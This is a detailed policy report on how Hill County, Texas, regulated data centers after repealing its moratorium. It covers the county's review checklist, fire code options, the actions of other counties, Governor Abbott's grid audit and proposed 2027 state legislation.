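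About 300 large data centers were going through Batch Zero at the time, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT had planned to finish its first study by April 9, 2027, but a senior official said in August that it would miss that date and could not yet give a new one. In September, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported that ERCOT would survey more than 400 sites for the audit. ERCOT aimed to deliver its findings by December 10.

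Before the audit, ERCOT had expected to finalize a plan for new transmission lines in fall 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). If Aquila is still in Batch Zero, the governor's audit has already delayed it much longer than Hill County did. ERCOT keeps information about individual customers confidential, so only RCM Hill or its utilities are likely to reveal whether the project kept its place.

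## The review checklist and fire rules that followed

The commissioners court adopted the Major Industrial Development Review Policy on June 4, at the same meeting where it repealed the moratorium. The policy listed what a company had to tell the county about a large development and made the company pay for outside engineers to check the answers. It did not forbid any kind of project. County Judge Shane Brassell told Goldenstein (2026) that the checklist's authority came from various state statutes.

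Residents campaigning against the projects had proposed the first draft. The court added several requirements after hearing public comment, The Lakelander reported. Developers would have to estimate how much water they would use during construction, submit an evacuation plan, and notify neighbors through signs near the site and newspaper notices. Less than four weeks later, on June 30, the court replaced this version with a much narrower one.

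### The review process

The June 4 policy had six steps:

1. **Submission:** The developer gives the county a package of documents about the project.
2. **Completeness check:** The county makes sure that nothing is missing.
3. **Deposit:** The developer puts $150,000 in escrow, meaning the money is set aside and the county can spend it only on the review.
4. **Independent review:** Outside engineers study the plans.
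5. **Advisory report:** The engineers give the county their findings, which the commissioners don't have to follow.
6. **Decision:** The commissioners court votes on the developer's request.

The request in the last step could be for a tax abatement or a road use agreement, for example. In a road use agreement, a company promises to maintain or repair the county roads its trucks use. The court could refuse either request, but it had no power to refuse the data center itself, and the policy couldn't give it that power.

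The $150,000 deposit would have paid for a serious review. At $200 an hour, it would have covered 750 hours of an engineer's time, or about 19 weeks of full-time work. For a company like Nexus, which is building near Hubbard, the deposit would have been less than 0.04% of the cost of one $400 million building. It would have been a heavier burden on a small solar project. In June the county accepted $50,000, a third of the deposit amount, from 3W Solar for work on a single county road under a road use agreement.

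On June 4, the court also voted to ask engineering firms for proposals to do the reviews. It is unclear whether the court has chosen a firm.

### The 13 groups of documents

The checklist covered 13 subjects, and the county has direct power over only some of them. For the rest, it could ask questions but would usually need another agency, or the developer's agreement, to change anything.

| Documents about | Who can mainly act on them |
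|---|---|
| Project ownership | Nobody, though the county learns whom to contact |
| Site plans | The county, on floodplains and the division of land |
| Road impacts | The county, on its own roads |
| Water use | The groundwater district or another water supplier |
| Wastewater disposal | The county for septic systems, the state for larger discharges |
| Drainage | The county |
| Electrical infrastructure | Utilities, ERCOT and state regulators |
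| Air emissions | The state environmental agency |
| Noise and lighting | Mostly nobody, unless the developer agrees to limits |
| Environmental studies | State and federal agencies |
| Hazardous materials | State and federal agencies, and the county through a fire code |
| Emergency planning | The county and its emergency services districts |
| Economic impacts | The county, when it considers a tax abatement |

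Developers would also have to supply technical studies of the effects on roads, groundwater, emergency services, flood risk, neighboring property and public infrastructure.

Several of the checklist items would have given the county information it lacked about earlier projects. For example, a noise study would have had to specify where Nexus planned to measure its 65-decibel limit, and an economic impact study would normally include the number of permanent jobs.

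A company could truthfully promise that its finished data center would use little water and still need a lot of it for years during construction. One Hood County project would use 95 million gallons to flush and fill its pipes, an average of about 37,000 gallons a day over seven years. That is most of the 50,000 gallons a day that its developer gave as the upper limit for three finished data centers.

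The ownership documents can help commissioners match a company to its project. On May 12 they received a letter from a solar company saying it was complying with a 2019 tax abatement agreement. The Lakelander reported that the commissioners couldn't tell which project the letter was about and noted that such companies often change their names and owners.

### The proclamation

The court also passed a proclamation on June 4, again working from a residents' draft. It states that large industrial projects must comply with federal, state and county laws and engineering standards. It cites the county's authority over roads, drainage, floodplains and the division of land, and directs developers to contact county departments early.

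The proclamation added little legally, since developers already had to obey the law. But its list of powers is more careful than the reasoning behind the moratorium. It names areas where state law gives counties a role and leaves out any general power to protect health and safety.

### What changed on June 30

| | June 4 version | June 30 version |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Any project the county judged likely to have substantial impacts | Only projects whose developer asks the county for a discretionary agreement |
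| Deposit | $150,000 | No fixed amount |
| Confidential terms | No stated right to withhold them | The developer may redact them |
| Documents | The full package | Only items relevant to the request |

The most important change is in who decides whether a project needs a review. Under the first version, the county decided based on the project's size. The second version applies only if the developer requests something the county is free to refuse, so the decision is largely the developer's. Developers' existing duties under state law continue whether or not the policy applies.

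The first version was ambiguous about a developer that sought no approval or agreement from the county. It covered the project if the county expected substantial impacts, but the package was due "prior to requesting" an approval or agreement, according to The Lakelander's summary. Such a developer could have argued that its package was never due. The county could have replied that the policy still applied, but it would have struggled to enforce it because it had no building permit to withhold.

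It also listed subdivision approvals among the county's discretionary actions, though they mostly aren't discretionary. When an owner divides land and submits a plat (a map of the new lots), a Texas county generally has to approve it if it meets the county's rules, and must decide by a deadline. A county that delayed a valid plat to get a noise study could easily have lost in court.

On June 10, the law firm K&L Gates had described the first version as a way to screen projects and force developers to disclose information. It thought this could affect a project's cost, timing and feasibility without formally blocking it, but noted that broader questions remained about whether the county had the authority to do this. The revision addresses much of that objection, because a county that may refuse a tax abatement for almost any reason can reasonably ask for information before it decides.

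Under the relevance rule, the information a developer must provide from the 13 groups depends on its request. For a road use agreement, it would have to provide truck counts, routes and the weight of its heaviest loads, but it could probably leave out its tenant's name and its plans for outdoor lighting. Developers can use the right to redact to protect information competitors would like to see, such as land prices and power contracts. They could also use it to hide facts that residents care about, such as who will use the data center.

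### Whether the lawsuit prompted the revision

The developer RCM Hill's lawsuit probably prompted the revision, but nothing public shows that the settlement talks did.

The county was still trying to end the case. After a closed session on June 9, County Attorney David Holmes said officials had hoped the repeal would lead to a quick dismissal, but the company had given no sign that it would drop the suit, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The court narrowed the policy three weeks later, and RCM Hill withdrew its suit about two weeks after that.

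The changes also suited RCM Hill, which believed it had to attest by July 10 that Project Aquila had every discretionary approval the county required. The June 4 policy could have caused the same problem as the moratorium's waiver, because Aquila was plainly a project with substantial impacts and the review ended in a decision by the commissioners. After June 30, a developer that wanted no agreement from the county could say with much more confidence that it needed no approval.

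But Holmes could have recommended the same changes even if RCM Hill had not asked for them. Before the moratorium, he had warned the court that its powers were limited, and another policy of doubtful legality would have risked another lawsuit. It is also unclear when the settlement talks began. KXXV's report on the settlement mentions the $100,000 payment but no promise to change the policy.

### A developer who wants a tax abatement

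Suppose a company plans a $400 million data center on unincorporated land and wants the county to exempt part of its value from property tax. This tax abatement is a discretionary agreement, so the June 30 policy applies.

The company might first have to wait to negotiate an abatement. In late April the commissioners rescinded their guidelines for negotiating abatements, and The Lakelander reported that the county could not negotiate with any company until it had revised them. State law requires a county to have such guidelines before it grants an abatement. Under the old ones, negotiations for data centers started at a 100% abatement, which Brassell considered a bad tactic. He wasn't convinced the county should grant abatements at all, and he hoped the pause would reduce the number of companies contacting him each week. It is unclear whether the court has adopted new guidelines.

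Once it can apply, the company submits the documents relevant to its request, which clearly include the economic study. The company might argue that its cooling system has nothing to do with its taxes, but the county could answer that cooling affects whether the project deserves a tax break. Commissioners in Floyd County planned to make air cooling a condition of an abatement for this kind of reason. The company would probably give in, because the court can vote no.

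The county could then use the engineers' report to bargain. If the report showed that the local fire department couldn't supply enough water, the commissioners could make hydrants and a storage pond a condition of the abatement. If it showed that the promised noise level was too loud at the nearest house, they could ask for a lower one. The final agreement would be a contract, so the county could enforce limits it has no power to impose by regulation.

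The county would still need someone to check that the company kept its promises. Brassell objected to the solar company's letter in May because it amounted to the company vouching for itself. "We don't have anybody checking on this," he said. State law requires abatement agreements to let the county inspect the property, so the county's main problem was a lack of staff.

### A developer who asks the county for nothing

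Suppose a second company buys a whole tract beside a state highway, outside any floodplain. It plans to burn gas for power, cool its computers with a closed loop, drill a well and pay its property taxes in full. The June 30 policy doesn't apply to it, so it doesn't have to submit a package, pay for a review or put up signs for the neighbors.

The company still needs a state air permit for the gas plant and a county permit for a septic system, and the groundwater district regulates the well. If part of the site were in a floodplain, the company would also need a county floodplain permit, which cost $100 in late 2025, according to Hill County's website. If it split the land into lots, it would have to follow the county's subdivision rules. The county requires developers to submit subdivision plans at least three days before a meeting of its Development Support Team. None of these rules would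 give the commissioners a vote on whether to allow a data center there.

So the policy has little effect on the projects that worried Brassell most, the ones he hears about through rumors of land sales. A company that doesn't want to talk to the county can avoid the review by not asking for anything. Nexus gave up its request for an abatement in April and kept building, which shows that this needn't be very costly.

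Many developers will want at least a road use agreement, though. Years of heavy trucks can ruin a narrow county road, so developers who need the road for deliveries have a reason to help maintain it. The agreement with 3W Solar worked well enough that Commissioner Jim Holcomb, who had voted against the company's tax abatement, praised its work on the roads. The company had also upgraded a second county road. A data center developer that asked for a similar agreement would fall under the policy, but the review would mostly concern roads.

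The first version would have covered more projects on paper, but it probably would not have produced more information. A company willing to ignore the county could also have ignored the checklist or sued over it.

### Use of the policy since June

No developer is known to have gone through the review under either version. One could have done so without making the news, but a large project that had notified its neighbors and the newspapers would probably have attracted attention.

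The closest known case is a solar project. When RCM Hill dropped its suit in July, resident Linda Pauley told KXXV that a company called Gransolar had withdrawn its request for a tax abatement, and she thanked the commissioners for not granting it. The revised policy covers such requests, but it is unclear whether Gransolar submitted any documents or whether the review played any part in its withdrawal.

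The company that was looking at land outside Hillsboro in November could be the first data center developer to use the process. It would have to submit a package if it wanted an abatement or a road use agreement. RCM Hill would have to do the same if it went ahead with Aquila and wanted either one.

### The plan for a fire marshal

The commissioners had no inspector and saw a county fire marshal partly as a way to fill that role. The idea had come up in their May 12 discussion of data centers, and it came up again when they read the solar company's letter. They postponed accepting the letter and said they intended to hire a marshal.

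A Texas county can appoint a fire marshal without adopting a fire code. The marshal investigates fires, can inspect buildings for fire hazards, and can order owners to fix them. A marshal could inspect a data center even if its developer had never asked for an agreement or gone through the review. But finding a hazard in a finished building is a poor substitute for checking the plans before construction.

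On June 4, Brassell said the state fire marshal's office was ready to help while the county worked to fill the position. The commissioners discussed the hiring again on June 23 but did not decide, KXXV reported. Melissa Awtry, a resident who regularly attends the court's meetings, told the station that the county needed a marshal because sending a dozen volunteers to a data center fire would be like using "a garden hose." It is unclear whether the county has hired anyone since.

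### Whether Hill County can adopt a fire code

A fire code sets rules for things like alarms, sprinklers, exits, fire truck access and firefighters' water supply. Chapter 233 of the Texas Local Government Code lets a county adopt one if it has more than 250,000 people or borders a county that does.

Hill County is far too small to qualify by its own population, but it qualifies because it borders McLennan County, which includes Waco. Texas law generally uses the latest federal census for such limits, and McLennan County's 2020 count of 260,579 was about 10,600 above the 250,000 threshold. Johnson and Ellis counties, Hill County's larger neighbors to the north, both have fewer than 250,000 people.

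The code could apply to new commercial buildings on unincorporated land, very likely including data centers. A developer would need a permit before starting construction. The county would have 30 days to approve or deny a complete application, and if it missed the deadline, the construction would count as approved.

The permit would be stronger than the review policy because it would be compulsory, covering even companies that ask the county for nothing. It would also require developers to show the county their plans before building, which alone would be a large improvement for a county that had been relying on rumors to count data centers.

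But the county could not use the fire permit as another moratorium, because it would have to issue one for any plan that met the code, even if every commissioner opposed the project. For the same reason, the permit is probably not the kind of discretionary approval that worried RCM Hill.

The code would have other gaps. Chapter 233 exempts industrial facilities whose own fire brigades meet federal workplace safety requirements, so some large power plants could be exempt. The law is written for buildings, so how it applies to battery containers standing in a field is less clear. A code adopted now would also come too late for the first Nexus building, which has been under construction since January.

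The court adopted an updated hazard mitigation plan on May 12, but residents were still asking about battery sites two weeks later. In June, the court added an evacuation plan to the checklist, which addresses part of that concern, but only for projects that go through the review.

### The warning about volunteer fire departments

On June 4, the court considered adopting national fire safety standards. Greg Brown, president of Emergency Services District 1, warned that these could include requirements for fire departments, which would force volunteer departments to buy expensive equipment and meet training and physical fitness rules. Some that relied on older volunteers might close. He thought the volunteer departments' insurance costs could double or triple.

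Brown predicted that "probably five fire departments" would be gone within six months if the court adopted the standards. At least ten departments in the county received state grants in 2026, so five would be at most half of the county's departments. Brown knew the departments well, but he doesn't seem to have named the five or explained how he reached the number.

His warning is a good reason to choose the standards carefully, but not to reject a fire code. Chapter 233 is about buildings, so a county can require a data center to have hydrants and sprinklers without adopting separate national standards for firefighters' fitness. The right code could help volunteers by making developers provide the water and access roads that small departments can't.

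The commissioners seem to have reached a similar view. They postponed the vote and began considering international model codes, which Brassell said focused more on development than on fire departments. Johnson and Ellis counties were working on their own versions, and Brassell had been talking with both.

Hill County planned to amend the codes to fit local conditions, but it can do little to weaken them. Chapter 233 requires a county's code to match one of two national models as they stood in 2005, or to be stricter. The county may also adopt newer editions. It could add rules for large battery rooms, but it would have trouble dropping a basic requirement that a builder found expensive. There is no sign that the court has adopted a fire code since it postponed the vote.

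### The emergency district resignations

Hill County has two emergency services districts. District 1 oversees fire response and District 2 oversees medical response, and the commissioners court appoints both boards, according to The Lakelander's *Commissioners discuss ESD 1 appointments* (2025).

Brown resigned on June 23, less than three weeks after he warned the court about the fire standards. The District 1 treasurer, Chad Wilson, resigned at the same meeting. Both blamed harassment and false accusations. The vice president, Jimmy Johnson, had resigned the previous Thursday. No direct evidence shows that any of the three left because of data centers or the fire code.

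Still, the timing was bad for the county, which was trying to write fire rules that volunteer departments could accept and had just lost the official who had explained their position. The district had more immediate problems. It pays departments for each call they answer, and David Hesselbrock, one of the two remaining members, told KXXV that the board had to vote before releasing the money. Belefanti reported that the vacancies could also delay routine spending, such as paying monthly bills and replacing worn tires.

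The commissioners planned a workshop for the following week to discuss what to do, according to KXXV's *Emergency service district members resign Tuesday in Hill County*. It is unclear when they filled the seats. The five-member board had two members left, so one appointment would have let the district resume paying its fire departments.

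## How other Texas counties and state officials responded

Before Hill County voted in May, County Judge Shane Brassell talked with many other county judges about pausing data centers. He told The Texas Tribune that they were waiting for someone else to go first. Hill County went first, and a developer sued it 15 days later. Only one other of Texas's 254 counties, Austin County, appears to have paused data center construction since.

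| County | Measure | Legal basis | Threat or lawsuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Zandt | Moratorium on solar, wind and battery projects, February 2026 | Unclear | None known | Adopted unanimously; current status unclear |
| Hood | Six-month pause on industrial development, February 2026 | A 1999 law on protecting its watershed | Two lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate | Rejected 3-2, twice |
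| Hood | Stricter development rules, March 2026 | The same law | Two lawsuits | One dismissed and now on appeal |
| Hays | Explored a moratorium | Unclear | None known | Apparently never adopted |
| Hill | Moratorium of up to a year, May 2026 | No specific law | $100 million lawsuit | Repealed after 23 days |
| Tom Green | Planned a moratorium | Unclear | Hill County's lawsuit served as a warning | Dropped the plan |
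| Austin | Moratorium on AI data centers and battery storage, July 2026 | Unclear | None known | Adopted; current status unclear |
| Johnson and Ellis | Fire codes | Chapter 233 of the Local Government Code | None known | In preparation in June 2026 |

### Whether Hill County was first

Hill County's order covered data centers, power plants and large batteries. It was the first only for data centers, because Van Zandt County had imposed a moratorium on green energy projects three months earlier.

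No earlier county moratorium in Texas has come to light. Commissioner Jim Holcomb, who proposed Hill County's, told FOX 4 that he couldn't confirm it was the first. He believed several other counties were considering pauses but didn't name them. MultiState, a company that tracks state and local legislation, calls Hill County the first, though it may be repeating press reports. Nobody seems to keep a complete list of what Texas commissioners courts adopt, so a small county could have acted earlier without attracting attention.

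### Hood County's two votes

Hood County rejected a moratorium even though it had a better legal argument for one than Hill County did. A 1999 state law gives Hood County special powers to protect the watershed that feeds Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. Commissioner Dave Eagle argued that the county could use those powers against industrial projects that threatened the watershed. On February 10, he proposed a six-month pause on new industrial development.

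Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney revealed that State Senator Paul Bettencourt had asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate counties that adopted a pause. Support for the moratorium collapsed at once, the Texas Tribune reported, and the court voted it down 3-2. "You've got to wonder what kind of backroom stuff is going on," Eagle said.

The letter may have mattered less than that account suggests. Two of the three members who voted no, County Judge Ron Massingill and Commissioner Kevin Andrews, had been saying that the county had little authority and couldn't afford the lawsuits. The letter could plausibly have changed only the third vote, although that would have been enough to decide the outcome. The court voted again two weeks later, when the threat was no longer a surprise, and the result was the same.

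Residents were furious. One told the commissioners at the second meeting to "step up or step down," KERA News (2026) reported. Besides requesting Paxton's opinion, the court asked Governor Greg Abbott to call a special session of the Legislature. Hood County Commissioners' Court's *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (2026) takes much of its wording from a resolution that the Texas Republican Party's executive committee adopted unanimously on February 7. Abbott's party was therefore pressing for action on data centers three months before Hill County voted.

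### Hood County's stricter rules

In March, Hood County's commissioners voted unanimously for measures short of a moratorium. The new rules required more information about large industrial projects and cut the share of a property that buildings, parking lots and other structures could cover from 50% to 10%. Matt Long, who helped write the rules as a member of the county's development commission, said the aim was to make them strict enough "so none of them come."

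The coverage limit alone would probably not achieve that. On the 862 acres of Fort Spunky, one of the proposed data centers, it would cut the area a developer could cover from 431 acres to 86. Four single-story buildings the size of the first one at Nexus, the campus under construction in Hill County, would take up about 45 acres. Parking, roads and a power plant would make it a tight fit, but a developer could buy more farmland.

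The court then voted 3-2 to revoke its approval of Fort Spunky's concept plan because a local water utility had refused to supply the site. The developer, Pacifico Energy, sued about three weeks later for at least $250,000, arguing that the county couldn't reject a project over water. A second lawsuit accused the county of illegally delaying two other projects after the commissioners twice put off voting on them.

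Texas Policy Research reports that a district court dismissed a suit over missed deadlines, apparently the second suit. The developers had argued that their plans were automatically approved when the county failed to decide in time, and they have appealed to the state's Second Court of Appeals. The dismissal was based mostly on procedure and the wording of the law, so it gives other counties little new power.

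Hood County rejected the moratorium partly to avoid going to court, but it ended up there anyway. It was defending decisions made under a specific state law, however, and it won an initial ruling in at least one case. Hill County had no such law supporting its order, and it can't copy Hood County's rules because the 1999 law doesn't apply to it.

One of Hood County's eight projects avoided the county's review another way. The city of Granbury annexed the site, which put it under city rules.

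### What counties did after the lawsuit

Robert Paterson, the land use professor, had thought in May that Hill County was on "good grounds." But in June he told The Fayette County Record that no other county would try a moratorium after seeing what happened. "You basically just get clubbed with a ridiculous amount of money," he said.

Tom Green County, in West Texas, dropped its plan for a moratorium because of the suit against Hill County, according to MultiState. But in July, Austin County, which has about 30,000 people and is west of Houston, not near the city of Austin, paused new AI data centers and battery storage to study their effects. Hill County had given the same reason for its moratorium, and there is no public evidence that Austin County had found a better legal basis.

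No one appears to have sued Austin County or Van Zandt County over their moratoriums, but that doesn't make the moratoriums lawful. A county order can stay in effect for its full term if no one with enough money at stake challenges it. RCM Hill had strong reasons to go to court quickly because it had an $80 million land deal and a July deadline. An early-stage solar company might prefer to wait or to build in the next county.

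Resident Linda Pauley suggested that Hill County copy Van Zandt County's moratorium. RCM Hill would probably not have sued over such an order, but only because it would not have covered data centers.

Hays County, between Austin and San Antonio, explored a moratorium but doesn't seem to have adopted one. Trey Wilson, a land use lawyer, told the San Marcos Daily Record that a city or county can't refuse a project just because it is controversial, or the developer could sue over its property rights.

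Other counties took fewer risks. Milam County asked for stricter statewide standards in a resolution, which has no legal force and so gives developers little to challenge. An East Texas county judge made a similar appeal to lawmakers in June, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *East Texas county judge urges state lawmakers to help locals* (2026).

Johnson and Ellis counties were working on fire codes, which have a much clearer legal basis than a moratorium but would not let them refuse a data center that complied. Like Hill County, each can adopt a fire code because it borders a county with more than 250,000 people.

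### Places with zoning power

Texas cities had many more options than counties. MultiState counted at least 100 data center measures that Texas municipalities had considered since July 2025. Most were general regulations or statements of disapproval, not moratoriums.

Forney, near Dallas, limits data centers to light industrial districts and requires 1,000 feet between them and any residential property. El Paso requires 300 feet and a special permit from the city council. Lewisville, another Dallas suburb, requires two public hearings before it will approve a data center. San Marcos used its zoning to ban new data centers. Several Fort Worth council members wanted a temporary pause while the city rewrote its rules.

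Even Forney's 1,000-foot buffer would not have satisfied everyone in Hill County. The man who wondered whether he would still see the stars from his porch lived 1,100 feet from a proposed site near Blum. But El Paso's and Lewisville's permits would let a city council vote on whether to allow a project, a power Hill County's commissioners never had.

Counties in many other states also have this kind of power. DeKalb County, Georgia, in the Atlanta area, stopped accepting applications for new data centers in 2025 and extended the pause into 2026 while it worked on zoning rules. No lawsuit seems to have cut the pause short. Georgia counties can zone, so DeKalb was suspending an existing permit process, which Hill County did not have.

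*Moratorium Nation*'s count of 222 communities by April 2026 includes moratoriums on solar, wind and battery projects, so the number for data centers alone is lower. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on new large data centers in July, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). The law firm found that at least 15 states had introduced or considered moratoriums or similar restrictions.

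### Governor Abbott's change of position

In November 2025 Abbott announced a $40 billion Google investment and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development." By the following summer he was campaigning for re-election on promises to restrict data centers.

Governor Greg Abbott announced his proposals on June 10, six days after Hill County repealed its moratorium. He wanted data centers to add power generation to the grid, pay for their own infrastructure, reuse their water and keep a minimum distance from homes. He also told the Public Utility Commission (PUC) to use its existing powers to protect household electricity bills, according to Warner, Thornton and Belcher (2026) in *Texas Gov. Greg Abbott Calls for Sweeping Legislative Action on Data Centers*. He did not recommend giving local governments more power, according to Martinez (2026) in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry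 crack down*.

On June 30 Abbott seemed to go further, saying at a campaign stop in East Texas, "We must prohibit them from building AI data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods." He also wanted to end the industry's state tax break, which Hill County Commissioner Martin Lake had complained about in April.

It is unclear what Abbott meant by a rural neighborhood. A ban on data centers throughout rural Texas would have stopped Project Aquila and most of the other projects proposed in Hill County, while a ban only next to groups of houses might have required no more than a strip of empty land around the site. Abbott's spokesperson told Goldenstein and Guo (2026, *Abbott calls for ban on data center development in rural Texas*) that the remark matched the June 10 letter, which suggests the narrower meaning.

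Holcomb had hoped state leaders would take Hill County's vote as "a plea for help," and the timing suggests the vote may have contributed to Abbott's change of position. But Hood County residents had also rallied at the Capitol in February, the Republican Party had already passed its resolution, and Abbott faced a close election. A Fox News poll that summer put him one percentage point ahead of his Democratic opponent, State Representative Gina Hinojosa, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

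### The statewide audit

On August 3, Abbott ordered an audit that held up new grid connections for data centers. If ERCOT meets its December 10 target, the audit will have taken 129 days, more than five times as long as Hill County's moratorium lasted.

Abbott had a much stronger legal basis for acting than the county did. The state already decides which large projects may connect to the grid, so he could pause that process without claiming a new power to stop construction.

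The audit also asked developers for much of what Hill County's June 4 checklist had covered. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), they had to report:

- who owned and controlled the project
- how much power and water it would use, and from what sources
- how it would cool its computers
- what tax breaks it received or expected
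- how it would limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors

The state could compel answers to its questions by refusing to connect a project to the grid. But ERCOT keeps details about individual customers confidential, so it is unclear how much of the information Hill County will see.

Hinojosa dismissed the order as a pause that "could be for one day" and called for a moratorium until the Legislature met. Public Citizen (2026), the consumer group that had defended Hill County, told a House committee on August 19 that the order was not a true moratorium. It wanted the state to suspend construction, land purchases, environmental permits, tax breaks and grid connections. It also warned that the order could encourage companies to build their own gas plants, because the order didn't cover plants that supply a data center directly.

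Neither the state's pause nor the county's stopped Nexus, the county's largest project, which has its own gas plant. Nexus had completed the funding for its first phase less than three weeks after Abbott's order.

### Paxton, Bettencourt and Miller

Paxton has not taken a public position on whether counties can pause construction. In August, while running for the U.S. Senate, he was still considering Hood County's request for an opinion. Executives and political committees of data center companies had given his political operation at least $448,000 by June, Love reported, citing the news outlet NOTUS. The donations don't show that he delayed the opinion to help the companies. Abbott called for new limits on data centers even though he had received more than $2 million from people and companies linked to the tech and AI industries.

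The wording of Delta County's request may make an answer less useful to Hill County. Delta's county attorney asked seven questions about whether counties have any "express, direct and specifically granted" authority to impose a moratorium on data centers, batteries or renewable energy, according to the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests*. Hill County's best argument was that its duties implied such a power, so Paxton could answer no to every question without rejecting that argument.

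Bettencourt opposed county moratoriums on policy grounds as well as legal ones. He told the Tribune that Texas couldn't let counties block growth with "a crazy patchwork quilt" of regulations. His view matters more because he chaired the Senate Committee on Local Government, which would likely handle bills on county powers.

Texas Policy Research makes the same argument in more detail. It worries that companies won't invest billions in a state where the rules differ from county to county. It also argues that nuisance law already protects neighbors by letting them sue when someone's use of land seriously interferes with their use of their own.

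The concern about different rules is reasonable, although rules already differ from city to city and companies keep building. Nuisance law is a weak substitute for rules made in advance, because a family in Hubbard would usually have to wait until the noise started and then pay lawyers to sue a company that had already spent billions of dollars.

Two state lawmakers publicly sided with Hood County's residents after the February vote, Texas Scorecard reported. Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller also called for a pause on data centers. His support helped opponents politically, but his department doesn't decide where companies can build data centers.

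### Bills for the 2027 session

House and Senate committees held hearings on data centers in the summer and fall of 2026. Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, the first day of filing for the next session, according to Ardary (2026) in *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*.

The most detailed data center proposal so far is Senate Bill 338, which State Senator Charles Perry, a Republican from Lubbock, filed that month. It would strengthen state regulation but, as described in The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026), would give counties no new power to refuse or pause a project. No bill giving counties like Hill that power has attracted much notice, though one could be among the hundreds already filed.

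SB 338 would still change several things for Hill County:

New data centers would have to use closed-loop cooling, a system at least as efficient, or an alternative water source such as seawater or salty groundwater. Developers would have to disclose how much water they expect to need, and operators would have to report how much they use each year. Hill County can ask for a forecast only when a developer wants an agreement, and it has no general way to check the forecast later.

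The PUC could set statewide standards for noise, light and distance, possibly including buffer zones and limits on outdoor lighting. Hill County has almost no power over any of these. The effect would depend on the standards, which the PUC would write after the bill passed.

A county could abate taxes on no more than half of a data center's market value. On a $400 million building, every 10 cents of county tax per $100 of value would bring in at least $200,000 a year, compared with $100,000 under a 75% abatement like Milam County's. Under Hill County's old guidelines, negotiations started at a full exemption, so the cap would also strengthen the county's bargaining position.

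The cooling rule may save less water than it appears to. The PUC told senators that data centers with evaporative cooling used about 3.8 times as much water for cooling as those with closed loops. If Aquila would need 11.7 million gallons a day with evaporative cooling, it would need about 3.1 million with closed loops at that ratio, but only 247,000 at the rate in Fort Spunky's plans.

The two figures may not be comparable, since the PUC's may cover data centers of different sizes and ages. Some systems that companies call closed-loop circulate liquid past the computers in sealed pipes but still evaporate water outdoors to remove the heat. The bill would do much more for Hill County if lawmakers defined "closed-loop" strictly or set a limit in gallons. Better data would also help, since only 155 of the 377 data centers (41%) that the PUC surveyed about their water use had answered on time.

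The state would enforce the bill by making compliance a condition of grid connections, local tax abatements and certain state approvals. That would give it strong leverage over a project like Aquila. The bill would be harder to enforce against a new campus that, like Nexus, made its own power and wanted no abatement, unless the state approvals included the campus's air permit.

The PUC also plans to ask lawmakers for broader authority over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. That could bring stricter rules to Hill County, but the county commissioners still wouldn't make the decisions.

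An earlier bill, State Representative Brent Money's *H.B. No. 5454*, came closer to what Brassell wanted. Proposed in 2025, it would have let counties require permits for certain industrial projects on unincorporated land, including wind and solar farms, but it did not become law. A similar law that covered data centers could let Hill County decide on each project and give it a permit process that it could try to pause. It would also expose the commissioners to more pressure from developers and residents, and probably to more lawsuits over individual permits.

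### Whether a new law would come in time

Perry had 15 joint authors for SB 338, all but one of them Republicans. Perry and the joint authors make up 16 of the Senate's 31 members, a bare majority. A bill needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to take effect immediately, or 21 senators and 100 of the 150 House members. Otherwise, it would probably not take effect until late summer.

Chris Kirby, a lawyer for data center companies, told E&E News that a new law could probably take effect no earlier than April or May 2027 (*Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar*). He expected ERCOT to have finished its Batch Zero studies by then. He thought that without a special session or a retroactive law, lawmakers could do little to require setbacks or efficient cooling at projects already under way.

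Kirby's clients would benefit if lawmakers accepted that view, but the problem is real. Nexus expects to finish its first building in October 2027, so a rule for future data centers would probably not apply to it. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to Aquila. The first Batch Zero study is running late, so lawmakers could pass a law in the spring before Aquila has a firm promise of power, if the project is still active by then.

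Hill County's moratorium could have lasted until May 12, 2027, close to the earliest date Kirby gave for a new law. It might have held back new construction on unincorporated land until the state had rules. Since the repeal, developers that need nothing from the county have been free to start building before those rules exist.
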